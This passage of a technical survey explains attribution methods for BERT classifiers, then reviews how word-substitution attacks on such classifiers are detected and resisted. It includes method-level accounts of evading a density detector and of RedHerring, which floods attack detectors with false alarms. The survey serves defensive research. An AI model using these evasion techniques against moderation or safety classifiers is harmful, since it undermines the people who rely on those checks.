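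They applied this to pre-trained BERT-base on Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' experiment. [SEP] again received large attention weights but contributed little. Heads that attended to it more tended to have a shorter f(x) vector for it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attending to [SEP] is a way for a head to do nothing. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights showed no such pattern.

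Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the sum to the rest of the attention block. The residual connection is already a sum, but the standard deviation s in layer normalisation depends on all the parts together. Their solution is to treat s as a constant, with the value that the model computed for this text:

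```
part after normalisation = γ ⊙ (part − mean of part) / s
```

γ is the learned scale. The parts now add up exactly to the normalised vector, apart from a learned shift.

They used this sum to estimate how much of a position's output comes from other positions. They added up the parts from other positions, then divided the length of the result by that length plus the length of the position's own part.

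| What the estimate includes | Average share from other positions, BERT-base |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Value norms | 85.2% |
| Attention weights and a fixed residual share of one half, as in rollout | 48.6% |
| Value norms and the actual residual | 22.3% |
| Value norms, the actual residual and layer normalisation | 18.8% |

Rollout therefore greatly overstates how much each layer mixes. The lower figure also roughly matches Brunner and colleagues' gradient measurements. If each of twelve layers kept 81% of a position's own content, about 8% would remain at the end, and they found a median of 10.7%. Both results are for BERT before fine-tuning and average over all kinds of token, so the [CLS] position of a trained classifier may well mix more.

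### GlobEnc and ALTI

These norms describe one layer at a time. To cover the whole encoder, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, put them in place of the attention weights in rollout. They also added the second residual connection and the second layer normalisation, but left out the feed-forward network between them because its non-linear function doesn't split into a sum. They judged each version by its rank correlation with a gradient-based score on fine-tuned BERT:

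| Scores combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual share of one half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Value norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| … with the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| … and the first layer normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| … and the second residual and normalisation (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from the value norms and the residual. Adding only the first normalisation makes the result much worse, and adding the second corrects this, perhaps because the learned scales of the two partly cancel. Including more of the encoder can therefore make a method less accurate if the matching parts are left out. Gradients are also an imperfect measure of accuracy.

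ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced in the same year, changes how to measure a part. A part can be long and still add little to the output, because another part cancels it. ALTI therefore asks how close each part is to the whole output vector y:

```
closeness of part j    = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − part_j‖₁)
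contribution of part j = closeness of part j / sum of all closeness values
```

The norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Suppose that the parts (3, 0), (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2) add up to the output (4, 0). By Euclidean length, the first part would get 42% of the credit and the others 29% each, although most of their length cancels out. ALTI gives the first part all the credit, because the other two are further from the output in the ‖·‖₁ norm than a vector of zeros is. This slightly understates the other two, since each supplies 0.5 of the 4. ALTI then combines the contributions from each layer by rollout.

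Ferrando and colleagues tested it by deleting words. These are the comprehensiveness scores for BERT, where higher is better:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.081 | 0.197 | 0.279 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

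A later subsection explains the two gradient methods. ALTI also did best on sufficiency, though on Yelp integrated gradients came within 0.002 or tied. Another table in the paper lists ALTI's Yelp comprehensiveness as 0.221, which would still be about twice the score of integrated gradients. On SST-2, GlobEnc did worse than the gradient scores it had closely matched.

ALTI leaves out the classification head, which Ferrando and colleagues list as a limitation. It measures how much of the [CLS] vector comes from each word, but not which class the word supports. In the toy example, "dull" would get a positive share like any other word.

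### DecompX, step by step

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) includes the feed-forward network and the classification head in the decomposition, and drops rollout. Rollout reduces each word's contribution to a single number before the next layer, which discards the contribution's direction. If "not" reaches [CLS] by two routes that carry opposite vectors, the vectors cancel in the model, but rollout adds their shares.

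DecompX instead splits the vector at each position i into parts x_i←k, one for each token k that contributes to it. At the start, the vector at position k comes entirely from token k. Each layer then updates all the parts.

**Attention.** Position i collects parts in the same proportions in which it collects whole vectors:

```
z_i←k = Σ_heads Σ_j α_ij x_j←k W_head
```

W_head combines the value matrix and the output matrix. After layer 1, the vector at "dull" has one part from "dull", one from "not" and smaller ones from the other tokens. If [CLS] gives this position a weight of 0.7 in layer 2, each part is multiplied by 0.7, and the part from "not" is still attributed to "not" when it reaches [CLS]. The attention weights are fixed at the values the model computed for the full text.

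For the residual connection, DecompX adds x_i←k to z_i←k. It then applies layer normalisation to each part using the standard deviation of the whole vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did.

**Biases.** The encoder also adds constant vectors that belong to no token. DecompX shares each bias b among the tokens:

```
share of token k = |b · z_i←k| / Σ_m |b · z_i←m|
```

Most of the bias goes to long parts that point along it or directly against it. This rule is a convention, and Modarressi and colleagues say that others are possible but that this one did well in preliminary tests.

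**Feed-forward network.** Its two matrices are linear, so they act on each part separately. The activation function between them, GELU in BERT, is not. DecompX replaces it, in each coordinate, by a straight line through the origin and the point that the model reached:

```
slope = f(total) / total
part after activation = slope × part before activation
```

If a coordinate totals 2, with 3 from "not" and −1 from "dull", GELU turns the 2 into 1.95. The slope, which is the output divided by the input, is 0.977. Multiplying each part by the slope gives 2.93 and −0.98, which add up to 1.95. A second residual connection and normalisation complete the layer.

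After layer 12, DecompX needs only the parts at [CLS]. It passes them through the classification head, first the pooler, where a line replaces tanh in the same way, and then W_cls. This gives each token one signed number per class, and the numbers for a class add up to its logit. Subtracting a token's number for one class from its number for another gives the token's contribution to the margin between the two classes.

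Dividing each vector into one part per token greatly increases the number of vectors to track. A text of 512 tokens has 512 parts at each of 512 positions, so a direct implementation handles about 262,000 vectors of 768 numbers in every layer, compared with 512 in an ordinary pass.

### How well DecompX predicts the effect of masking

Modarressi and colleagues ranked each text's tokens by score, replaced the highest-ranked ones with [MASK] and recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability, averaged over several masking levels. The table gives this drop for fine-tuned BERT-base, where higher is better, with three reduced versions of DecompX at the bottom.

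| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| … without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| … without the feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
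| … without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX leads on every dataset by a wide margin. It also did well when the test kept the highest-ranked tokens and masked the rest. With 10% of the tokens left, accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%. It fell by 7.34 points with the next-best vector-based method and by 15.6 with the best gradient method. ALTI's advantage over gradient methods held only for sentiment and hate speech. Integrated gradients did better on MNLI and QNLI, where the input is a pair of texts.

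The reduced versions suggest that nearly all of DecompX's lead depends on the head. Without it, DecompX is worse than ALTI on SST-2 and HateXplain, about level with integrated gradients on QNLI and barely ahead on MNLI. The head both picks out the directions in the [CLS] vector that matter for the decision and gives the scores a sign.

Signs alone give a method a large advantage in this test. Ranking with signs masks the words that support the predicted class first and leaves the opposing words in place, while ranking by size masks both kinds together. This is probably why DecompX pushed average accuracy on SST-2 down to 40.8%, which is below chance. GlobEnc and ALTI have no signs, and the team also reduced each token's gradient scores to a length, which discards their signs. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of following the vectors from the benefit of knowing whether each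 word supports or opposes the predicted class. Integrated gradients with the signs kept would have been a better comparison.

Dividing the biases among the tokens barely changes these scores. Modarressi and colleagues still defend it because, without it, the contributions no longer add up to the logit, and special tokens such as [SEP] get implausibly large contributions.

### Exact sums and the effect of deleting a word

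It would be natural to read a contribution of −0.8 as "without this word, the margin would be 0.8 higher". DecompX doesn't guarantee that. The simplest illustration uses ReLU, an activation function that outputs positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two words send +4 and −5 to one coordinate:

```
with both words:       ReLU(4 − 5) = ReLU(−1) = 0
slope of the line:     0 / (−1) = 0
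contributions:         0 × 4 = 0   and   0 × (−5) = 0
without the second:    ReLU(4) = 4
```

The contributions correctly add up to the output, 0. But they suggest that neither word matters, even though deleting the second would raise the output to 4. The second word was suppressing the first, and the line through the origin cannot represent that.

BERT's GELU behaves similarly. GELU(−1) is −0.16, so the slope is 0.16 and the contributions are +0.63 and −0.79. Deleting the second word raises the output by 4.16, far more than the 0.79 its contribution implies.

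Keeping the attention weights constant causes the same kind of error. In the third section's classifier, which has one attention head and 20 tokens, one token takes 51.4% of the attention and each of the others has a value of +0.5. If the dominant token's value is 0, its contribution is zero and the margin is 0.24. But deleting that token shifts its attention to the other tokens, which raises the margin to 0.5. Holding the standard deviation in layer normalisation constant adds further error, since deleting a word would change it.

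Deleting one word at a time can also miss a word's contribution. Modarressi and colleagues give the example "The movie was great and amusing", where removing either adjective may leave the prediction unchanged because the other is enough. Suppose each adjective adds 1 to a coordinate whose output can't exceed 1. Deleting either one leaves the output at 1, while the line through the origin gives each adjective 0.5, which is arguably the better description.

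They use this argument against *Value Zeroing*, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the other tokens' vectors change direction. Its developers had checked their whole-model scores against the effect of deleting one token at a time. Value Zeroing did poorly in the DecompX team's masking tests on RoBERTa, although the team concedes differences in the set-up may have contributed.

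### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient methods take the model as it is and need none of these constants. The simplest signed score multiplies the input gradient g_j by the token's embedding:

```
score(j) = g_j · x_j
```

By the estimate from the third section, this is roughly how much the margin would fall if the embedding of token j shrank to zero. That estimate is accurate only for small changes, and shrinking a real embedding to zero is a large change. The scores also don't generally add up to the margin, as *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) points out in a comparison with methods that do divide the output.

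Gradient times input, like the gradient alone, also understates contributions where the pooler's tanh is saturated, or nearly flat. If the input to one coordinate's tanh is 3, the output is 0.995 but the slope is 0.0099, so the score is 0.03, even though setting that input to zero would remove the whole 0.995.

Integrated gradients deals with this by following the gradient all the way from a baseline input b to the actual input x. As *Progressive Inference* (2024) describes it, the method averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies the average by their difference. With m steps, the score of token j is

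```
score(j) = (x_j − b_j) · (1/m) Σ_{c=1..m} g_j at the point b + (c/m)(x − b)
```

As m grows, the sum of the scores approaches margin(x) − margin(b). With a baseline of 0, the saturated coordinate gets a score of 0.995.

The baseline determines what the scores explain. Ferrando and colleagues replaced every word with [MASK], so their scores explain why a review gets a different result from a row of masks. A common alternative is a vector of zeros, but Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that it may work less well. They add that users normally have no correct explanation to tune the baseline against. The number of steps also matters. Ferrando and colleagues used 100, while the DecompX comparison used a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps.

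Applied to the ReLU example, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Score of the +4 | Score of the −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin (DecompX) | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (4, 0) | 0 | −4 |
| Output with the part minus output without it | 0 | −4 |

Along the path from the baseline (0, 0), the total is always negative, so the gradient is always zero. The baseline (4, 0) removes only the second part, and the path from there crosses the region where the total is positive and ReLU's gradient is not zero. When a baseline removes only one input, that input's score must equal the effect of removing it, because the scores add up to the difference in output and nothing else has changed. But each word then needs its own baseline and path, and running the model without the word would give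 the same number with less computation.

### AttCAT, a gradient-attention hybrid

Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, combine gradients with attention. At every layer ℓ, AttCAT multiplies the hidden state of token i by the gradient of the class logit at that point, then weights the result by attention. It averages over heads and adds up the layers:

```
score(i) = Σ_ℓ  mean over heads of  α_i(ℓ) · [ ∂y_c/∂h_i(ℓ) ⊙ h_i(ℓ) ]
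```

For "i do not like this movie", classified as negative, AttCAT gives "not" a score of +0.72 and "like" −0.37. Deleting the top-scored words from BERT's input lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.371 on SST-2 and 0.528 on IMDb, compared with 0.354 and 0.421 for the strongest older method. AttCAT was slightly behind on QQP, the duplicate-question task. These results can't be compared with DecompX's, because the two teams removed words differently and averaged over different ranges. Neither team tested the other's method, and Qiang and colleagues didn't compare AttCAT with integrated gradients.

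The formula is a heuristic. The attention weight α_i has only one index, so it is unclear whether it means the attention that token i gives or receives. The residual connection carries information from layer to layer, so summing over layers counts much of it several times, and the scores have no fixed total. From the second layer on, the hidden state at each position also contains information from other words, but AttCAT attributes all of it to the word at that position in the input.

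In the example, the scores fade towards the top of the encoder and are zero for every word in the last layer. Qiang and colleagues attribute the fading to hidden states becoming more alike. The last-layer scores are zero simply because the classification head takes only the [CLS] vector as input, so the gradient at every other position is exactly zero.

### Which question each method answers

| Method | Question | What the scores add up to |
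|---|---|---|
| Value norms | How long is the vector that attention brings from this position, in this layer? | No fixed total |
| ALTI | What share of the final [CLS] vector comes from this token, whichever class it supports? | 1 |
| DecompX | How does the logit divide among the tokens if attention weights, scales and slopes stay as they are? | The logit |
| Length of the input gradient | How sensitive is the margin to a small change in this embedding? | No fixed total |
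| Gradient times input | How much would the margin fall if this embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed the same? | The margin only in special cases |
| Integrated gradients | How does the difference from a baseline text divide among the tokens? | The difference in margin |
| AttCAT | Which tokens rank highest when gradients and attention both count? | No fixed total |
| Deletion | What would the classifier output without this word? | No fixed total |

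GlobEnc asks the same question as ALTI but measures the parts by their length.

If a moderation system blocks someone's comment, that person probably wants to know what to change, and deleting or replacing words shows this directly. A developer who wants to know where a logit of 3.2 came from needs word contributions that add up to that value, and should read them as describing only that computation. Using either kind of score for the other purpose is risky, even if the method works as intended.

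### Tests and successors from 2025 and 2026

Dividing the logit did better than gradients in the masking tests, but a 2025 test on BERT gave a less clear result. Arras and colleagues hid the verb in each sentence and used each method to identify the words that led the model to score the singular or the plural form higher. They counted the verb's subject as the right answer and located it with an automatic parser. One of the methods was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards from the logit through the layers. The version they tested treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants and passes credit through activation functions unchanged. Apart from the biases, these are DecompX's rules applied in the opposite direction, so the two methods should give nearly the same scores, and LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. A variant called AttnLRP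 also passes credit through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

The table shows how often one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject:

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 68.8% | 56.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 64.1% |
| Length of the input gradient | 77.5% | 55.5% |
| Gradient times input, with signs | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 8.0% |

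AttnLRP's lead over LRP suggests that treating the attention weights as constants loses useful information. On BERT-base, the plain gradient does as well as AttnLRP and better than LRP. Signed gradient times input does poorly, which also complicates the objection to the DecompX comparison, because keeping the signs might not have helped that baseline.

These results may not carry over directly to [CLS] classifiers. The model's prediction in this test came from the masked position, and the test rewards methods for finding the grammatical subject, though a model could in principle predict correctly from other clues. The ranking of the methods also changed with the model. On GPT-2, the best was ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI that, unlike ALTI, divides the logit. Arras and colleagues didn't run it on BERT because BERT's placement of layer normalisation would have required a substantial redesign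 of the method.

Three papers from 2025 extend or apply these ideas. *DePass* splits the hidden states of generative language models by token and follows the parts to the output, much as DecompX does for encoders. *FrugalPrompt* uses GlobEnc and DecompX to decide which parts of a language model's prompt can be left out. *Contrast-CAT*, which contrasts activations, reports better faithfulness than other attribution methods on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Each paper comes from the team that developed the method it presents, so each team has an interest in favorable results.

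An explanation can also score well in a masking test while covering only a narrow range of words. In *DMDIntel* (2026), masking the words that integrated gradients picked out on HateXplain lowered accuracy a lot, but these were mostly a small set of explicit slurs and similar terms. The method often missed words that people had marked because they made a comment hateful in context.

*Behind the [MASK]* (2026) compares classifiers that detect dementia from text, including a BERT that classifies from the [CLS] vector and a model that classifies from the vector at a [MASK] position in a prompt. Removing the words with the highest positive scores lowered the [CLS] classifier's predicted probability of dementia, and putting such words back raised it steadily. For the [MASK] classifier, removing the words had little effect and putting them back did not restore the probability, even though its final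 vector separated the diagnoses best.

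## Can the [CLS] vector be used to detect attacks or be made to resist them?

If word-substitution attacks push the [CLS] vector into regions where vectors from ordinary texts are rare, a defender can detect the attacks by checking for vectors in those regions. LMSanitator does something similar for backdoors, but it checks for specific vectors identified in advance.

### Measuring the distance from ordinary texts

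Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, built a detector on this idea. They run the classifier on its own training texts, collect the final feature vector of each text and fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud to every class. The cloud for class k has a centre μ_k, the mean of the vectors, and a covariance matrix Σ_k, which describes how far they spread in each direction. For a new vector z, the detector computes

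```
D_k(z)²  = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)
density  ∝ exp(−D_k(z)² / 2)
```

and flags the text if the density is too low. Because of the inverse covariance, a deviation counts for more in directions where the class varies little. Yoo and colleagues describe the feature vector as the output of the last attention layer, before dropout and the fully connected layer. In a standard BERT classifier, this is most likely the [CLS] vector or its pooled version.

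Suppose each [CLS] vector has two numbers. Positive reviews centre on (3, 0) and negative ones on (−3, 0), and the classifier uses only the sign of the first number. In both classes, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.25. If each class is Gaussian, a cut-off of 4.61 on the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class centre wrongly flags 10% of ordinary vectors.

| Text | Vector | Decision | Squared distance from the nearest centre | Flagged |
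|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positive review | (1.5, 0.3) | Positive | 2.61 | No |
| Attacked review, just past the boundary | (−1, 1.5) | Negative | 13.00 | Yes |
| Attacked review, pushed further | (−2.5, 0.2) | Negative | 0.41 | No |

In the second row, 9 of the 13 come from the second number, which has no effect on the decision. The detector can therefore use directions of the [CLS] vector that the classification head ignores. The third row shows how an attack can escape detection.

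The fit is harder with 768 numbers because the training vectors have a variance of only about 10⁻¹² in some directions, and dividing by it turns rounding noise into huge distances. Yoo and colleagues first reduce each vector to 100 features with kernel PCA, a non-linear method that keeps the main patterns of variation. They then estimate the centre and covariance from slightly more than half of the training texts, choosing those whose vectors form the most compact group so that outliers don't distort the estimate. The fit takes about 25 seconds and needs no attacked texts.

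The table shows the share of successful attacks on BERT that the detector caught when it also flagged 10% of ordinary texts. PWWS replaces words with dictionary synonyms, and BAE uses a second BERT to suggest replacements.

| Attack | IMDb | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96.6% | 95.8% | 66.1% |
| PWWS | 87.8% | 88.7% | 54.3% |
| BAE | 93.8% | 96.6% | 48.0% |
| TextFooler with a stricter similarity limit | 98.8% | 98.2% | not tested |

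Most attacked vectors from longer texts lie in unusual positions, but the detector misses a third to a half of those from SST-2's short sentences. The corrections to the fit also matter, since a plain Gaussian fitted to the raw vectors caught 86.3% of the IMDb reviews that TextFooler had altered and 33.3% of the SST-2 sentences.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a problem in practice. If 100 of 10,000 reviews are attacked, the detector catches about 97 and also flags 990 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. This problem is less visible on the benchmark because the proportion of attacked texts is far higher there than on most sites.

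Yoo and colleagues tested attackers who know about the detector. In one test, the attack continues after the decision flips until the text is closer to the wrong class, as in the third row of the example. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random attacked text looks more unusual than a random ordinary one. For TextFooler on IMDb, AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7% with BERT and from 98.6% to 92.9% with RoBERTa. Five more training steps on 80 previously caught texts taught the classifier to be unsure about such texts and raised AUC to 95.6% with BERT and 94.5% with RoBERTa. On RoBERTa, the stronger attack needed 786 queries per text instead of 625.

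They acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model could optimise directly against the detector's score. They approximated such an attack by altering texts until the classifier was completely wrong about them. These texts evaded the detector, but they contained more grammatical errors and differed more from the originals in meaning. The detector therefore makes it harder, though not impossible, to attack the classifier without visibly damaging the text.

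### Masking words to test stability

Another sign of an attack is a representation that changes too easily. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from the idea that attacked texts lie near decision boundaries, where small changes have large effects. Their detector ranks the words by the length of the input gradient, masks the top 20 one at a time and measures how far the text's vector turns:

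```
e(T) = average of the last-layer vectors of the text's tokens, without special tokens
s_k  = 1 − cos( e(T), e(T with word k masked) )
```

A small recurrent network with about 257,000 parameters takes the values of s_k and the gradient scores as input, in word order, and classifies the text as an attack or not. Unlike the density detector, it needs attacked texts for training.

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on RoBERTa and DeBERTa with three datasets and three attacks. DeepWordBug, the only attack not described earlier, misspells words. The table gives detection accuracy averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, on test sets where random guessing would get 50%. The last column gives the accuracy of an older detector, which measures how sharply the loss rises around a text.

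| Attack | GPS, gradient ranking | GPS, attention rollout | GPS, random words | Sharpness detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | 89.4% | 79.3% | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 92.9% | 85.4% | 83.4% | 84.9% |

Tuck and Verma summarise GPS's accuracy as over 85%, but it is lower in five of the 18 settings, all of which use BERT-Attack. The lowest is 75.5%, for DeBERTa on IMDb. Choosing words by attention rollout works little better than choosing them at random, which is consistent with the low correlation between rollout and gradients in sentiment classifiers.

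On average, masking a top-ranked word turned the [CLS] vector about twice as far in attacked texts (0.028) as in ordinary ones (0.014). Tuck and Verma attribute this to the replaced words, but masking random words gave almost the same ratio, 0.026 to 0.013. The whole text therefore seems to be unstable, perhaps because the attack left it near the decision boundary. This evidence isn't conclusive, because random selection also hits some replaced words, especially in short articles.

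GPS measures the average of the token vectors and leaves out [CLS], so it reflects an attack on a [CLS] classifier only indirectly. The same method would work on the [CLS] vector, but Tuck and Verma don't report that calculation.

The detector transfers fairly well between datasets, with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.88, but less reliably between attacks. After training on DeepWordBug, it scored 0.943 on that attack and only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. The detector needs one extra run of the classifier per masked word, though masking five words instead of 50 keeps about 98% of the performance. Tuck and Verma didn't test an attacker who knows about GPS and tries to keep the masking effects small.

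### Inferring how an attack was made

An operator might also want to know what kind of attacker they face, such as whether the attacker has a copy of the model. In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers to infer three properties of an attack from the altered text. They used eleven attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and the related encoder XLNet, across five sentiment and abuse datasets.

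| Property | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Did the attacker have access to the model? | 74% |
| Did the attack change words or characters? | 75% |
| Did the attack try to keep the text coherent? | 78% |

Guessing would score 50% on each. These results use the mean and variance of the activations in each layer of the attacked model. A standard BERT sentence vector did worse on all three. Xie and colleagues think this may be because attacks introduce rare words that pre-trained BERT represents poorly.

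The labels make the first result hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues say they count attacks that use the model's probabilities as having access to the model, yet they list TextFooler, which needs those probabilities, as an attack without access. They list only HotFlip and TextBugger as having access, so a classifier could score well by recognising the typical edits of these two without learning anything general about access.

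The model's activations also lose their advantage on new data. When Xie and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, accuracy was 50 to 55% with activations and 54 to 63% with the BERT vector. They did not test attackers who disguise their method.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker who can't evade a detector may still be able to make it useless. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a hypothetical site where a classifier checks each post, a detector looks for signs of an attack, and a human moderator reviews every alarm. The attack adds words to a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right label. If this happens often, moderators waste time and may stop trusting the detector.

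RedHerring finds influential positions by deleting words, as TextFooler does. It then uses a BERT model to generate words to insert there, and keeps those that make the detector more likely to flag the text as an attack while the classifier still labels it correctly.

Rusert tested three detectors. WDR deletes each word and looks at how the logits change, FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and looks for a drop in the score, and UAPAD adds a fixed perturbation and checks whether the label changes. This table gives the share of texts the detectors flagged, calculated from Rusert's accuracy figures.

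| Classifier and dataset | Detector | Original texts | After RedHerring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes reviews | WDR | 33.5% | 83.7% |
| | FGWS | 15.5% | 79.1% |
| | UAPAD | 26.7% | 75.8% |
| RoBERTa, IMDb reviews | WDR | 12.5% | 24.6% |
| | FGWS | 7.9% | 78.4% |
| | UAPAD | 12.6% | 34.8% |

Across all the main tests, detection accuracy fell by an average of 39 points for WDR and UAPAD and 62 for FGWS, while the classifiers became slightly more accurate. Short texts were more vulnerable, presumably because one added word changes them more.

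Rusert counts these alarms as errors because the classifier's decision is still correct. Arguably, the detector is right in a sense, since someone did alter the texts to interfere with the system. Either way, a moderator has the same flagged posts to review.

Three annotators saw each text with the classifier's and detector's outputs and judged whether an attack was taking place. The majority judgment matched the detector's on 41% of RedHerring texts, 67% of PWWS texts and 87% of unaltered texts. The sample was small, with 40 texts of each kind, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

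Rusert proposes accepting a detector's alarm only if the classifier's confidence is below about 90%. Ordinary attacks tend to leave the classifier's confidence low, while RedHerring keeps it high. On AG News, this change raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6% but lowered its detection of PWWS attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped much less. When Rusert attacked the retrained detector on Rotten Tomatoes, its accuracy was 12% to 16%, compared with 3% to 11% before retraining.

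Attackers could get around the confidence check. The stronger attack in Yoo and colleagues' experiment continues after the decision flips, so it could push the classifier above 90% confidence and suppress the alarm. RedHerring could also be changed to lower the confidence below 90% without flipping the decision. Rusert applied the check only to texts from the existing attacks, so neither possibility has been tested. Rusert also did not test RedHerring on the density detector or GPS, although GPS, like WDR, reacts to the removal of single words.

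A detector's alarms are therefore better used to prioritize posts for human review than to block them automatically. With automatic blocking, anyone who can edit a text could get it blocked by making it look attacked. Limiting how many alarms one account can send to moderators would also make RedHerring less effective.

### Adversarial training and InfoBERT

A classifier resists an attack if its decision stays correct despite it. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to repair toxicity classifiers by setting particular attention heads to zero, but this mostly made the classifiers more lenient. Training the whole classifier on difficult inputs is more common.

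Adversarial training on embeddings creates these inputs without searching for words. For each training text x with label y, it looks for a small shift δ of the embeddings that raises the loss, then trains the model to classify the shifted text correctly:

```
minimise over the model's weights:
    average over (x, y) of   max  Loss( f(x + δ), y )
                           ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

The program approximates the inner maximum by moving δ along the gradient of the loss and scaling it back whenever its length exceeds ε. FreeLB, a widely used version, takes several such steps for each batch. A shifted embedding usually matches no real word, and the embedding of an actual substitute may be more than ε away from the original, so this training doesn't necessarily protect against word substitution.

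Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, add two terms that control what information the model uses. Both rely on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. Training maximises

```
I(Y; T) − nβ Σ_i I(X_i; T_i) + α Σ_j I(T_kj; Z)
```

X_i is a word, T_i is its vector after the embedding layer, Y is the label, and Z is the final-layer [CLS] vector. α and β set the strength of the extra terms. The first term rewards correct classification. The second penalizes embeddings that carry more detail about each word than the task needs. The third encourages the [CLS] vector to share information with words k_j that the method selects as stable.

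InfoBERT selects these words by the length of their loss gradients. It leaves out those with the largest gradients, which an attacker could exploit most easily, and those with the smallest, such as punctuation, which probably carry little information about the label. It might keep the words between the 50th and 80th percentiles. InfoBERT can't compute the mutual information exactly, so it trains a small network to distinguish the selected words' vectors from the others, given the [CLS] vector.

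This selection could work poorly on short sentiment texts. In "The film was not dull", the words with the largest gradients are probably "not" and "dull", so InfoBERT would tie [CLS] to "film" or "was" instead. The first term would still push the model to use "not" and "dull". Wang and colleagues tested InfoBERT on entailment and question answering, where the evidence is usually spread over more words.

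They trained large models on SNLI and MNLI, then tested them on ordinary texts and on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the standard version of the same model.

| Model | Training | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, attacked | MNLI, ordinary | MNLI, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Standard | 91.3% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| | InfoBERT | 91.7% | 36.7% | 86.2% | 43.5% |
| | FreeLB | 92.4% | 46.6% | 86.9% | 60.0% |
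| | Both | 92.2% | 50.8% | 87.2% | 61.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | Standard | 92.6% | 19.4% | 90.8% | 24.9% |
| | InfoBERT | 93.3% | 42.5% | 90.5% | 50.3% |
| | FreeLB | 93.4% | 41.2% | 90.1% | 49.5% |
| | Both | 93.1% | 43.4% | 90.7% | 56.9% |

The defences lower scores on ordinary texts by at most 0.7 points in this table. InfoBERT takes a third to a half less time to train than FreeLB.

The gains under attack are much less certain, because Wang and colleagues never ran TextFooler against the defended models. They used texts it had already altered to fool the standard models, and a different model might classify many of these correctly even without a defence. In their results, standard RoBERTa-large scored 56.6% on the SNLI texts made for BERT and 68.1% on the MNLI texts, better than BERT with both defences. On the texts made for RoBERTa, standard BERT-large scored 44.9% for SNLI and 57.0% for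 MNLI, slightly better than RoBERTa with both defences. Testing a second standard BERT, fine-tuned with a different random seed, would have shown how much of the gain comes merely from using a different model.

InfoBERT's gains were more modest on ANLI, a set of entailment questions that people wrote to fool such models. When the models were trained only on SNLI and MNLI, InfoBERT raised BERT's accuracy from 26.5% to 28.7% and RoBERTa's from 33.2% to 36.2%. These scores are close to chance, since each question has three possible answers. Adding ANLI's training examples and another dataset raised standard RoBERTa to 53.7%, and InfoBERT raised it further to 57.3%. Training on examples of the attack helped far more than InfoBERT's extra terms, but a defender has such examples only if the attack is already known.

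### Randomised tokenisation

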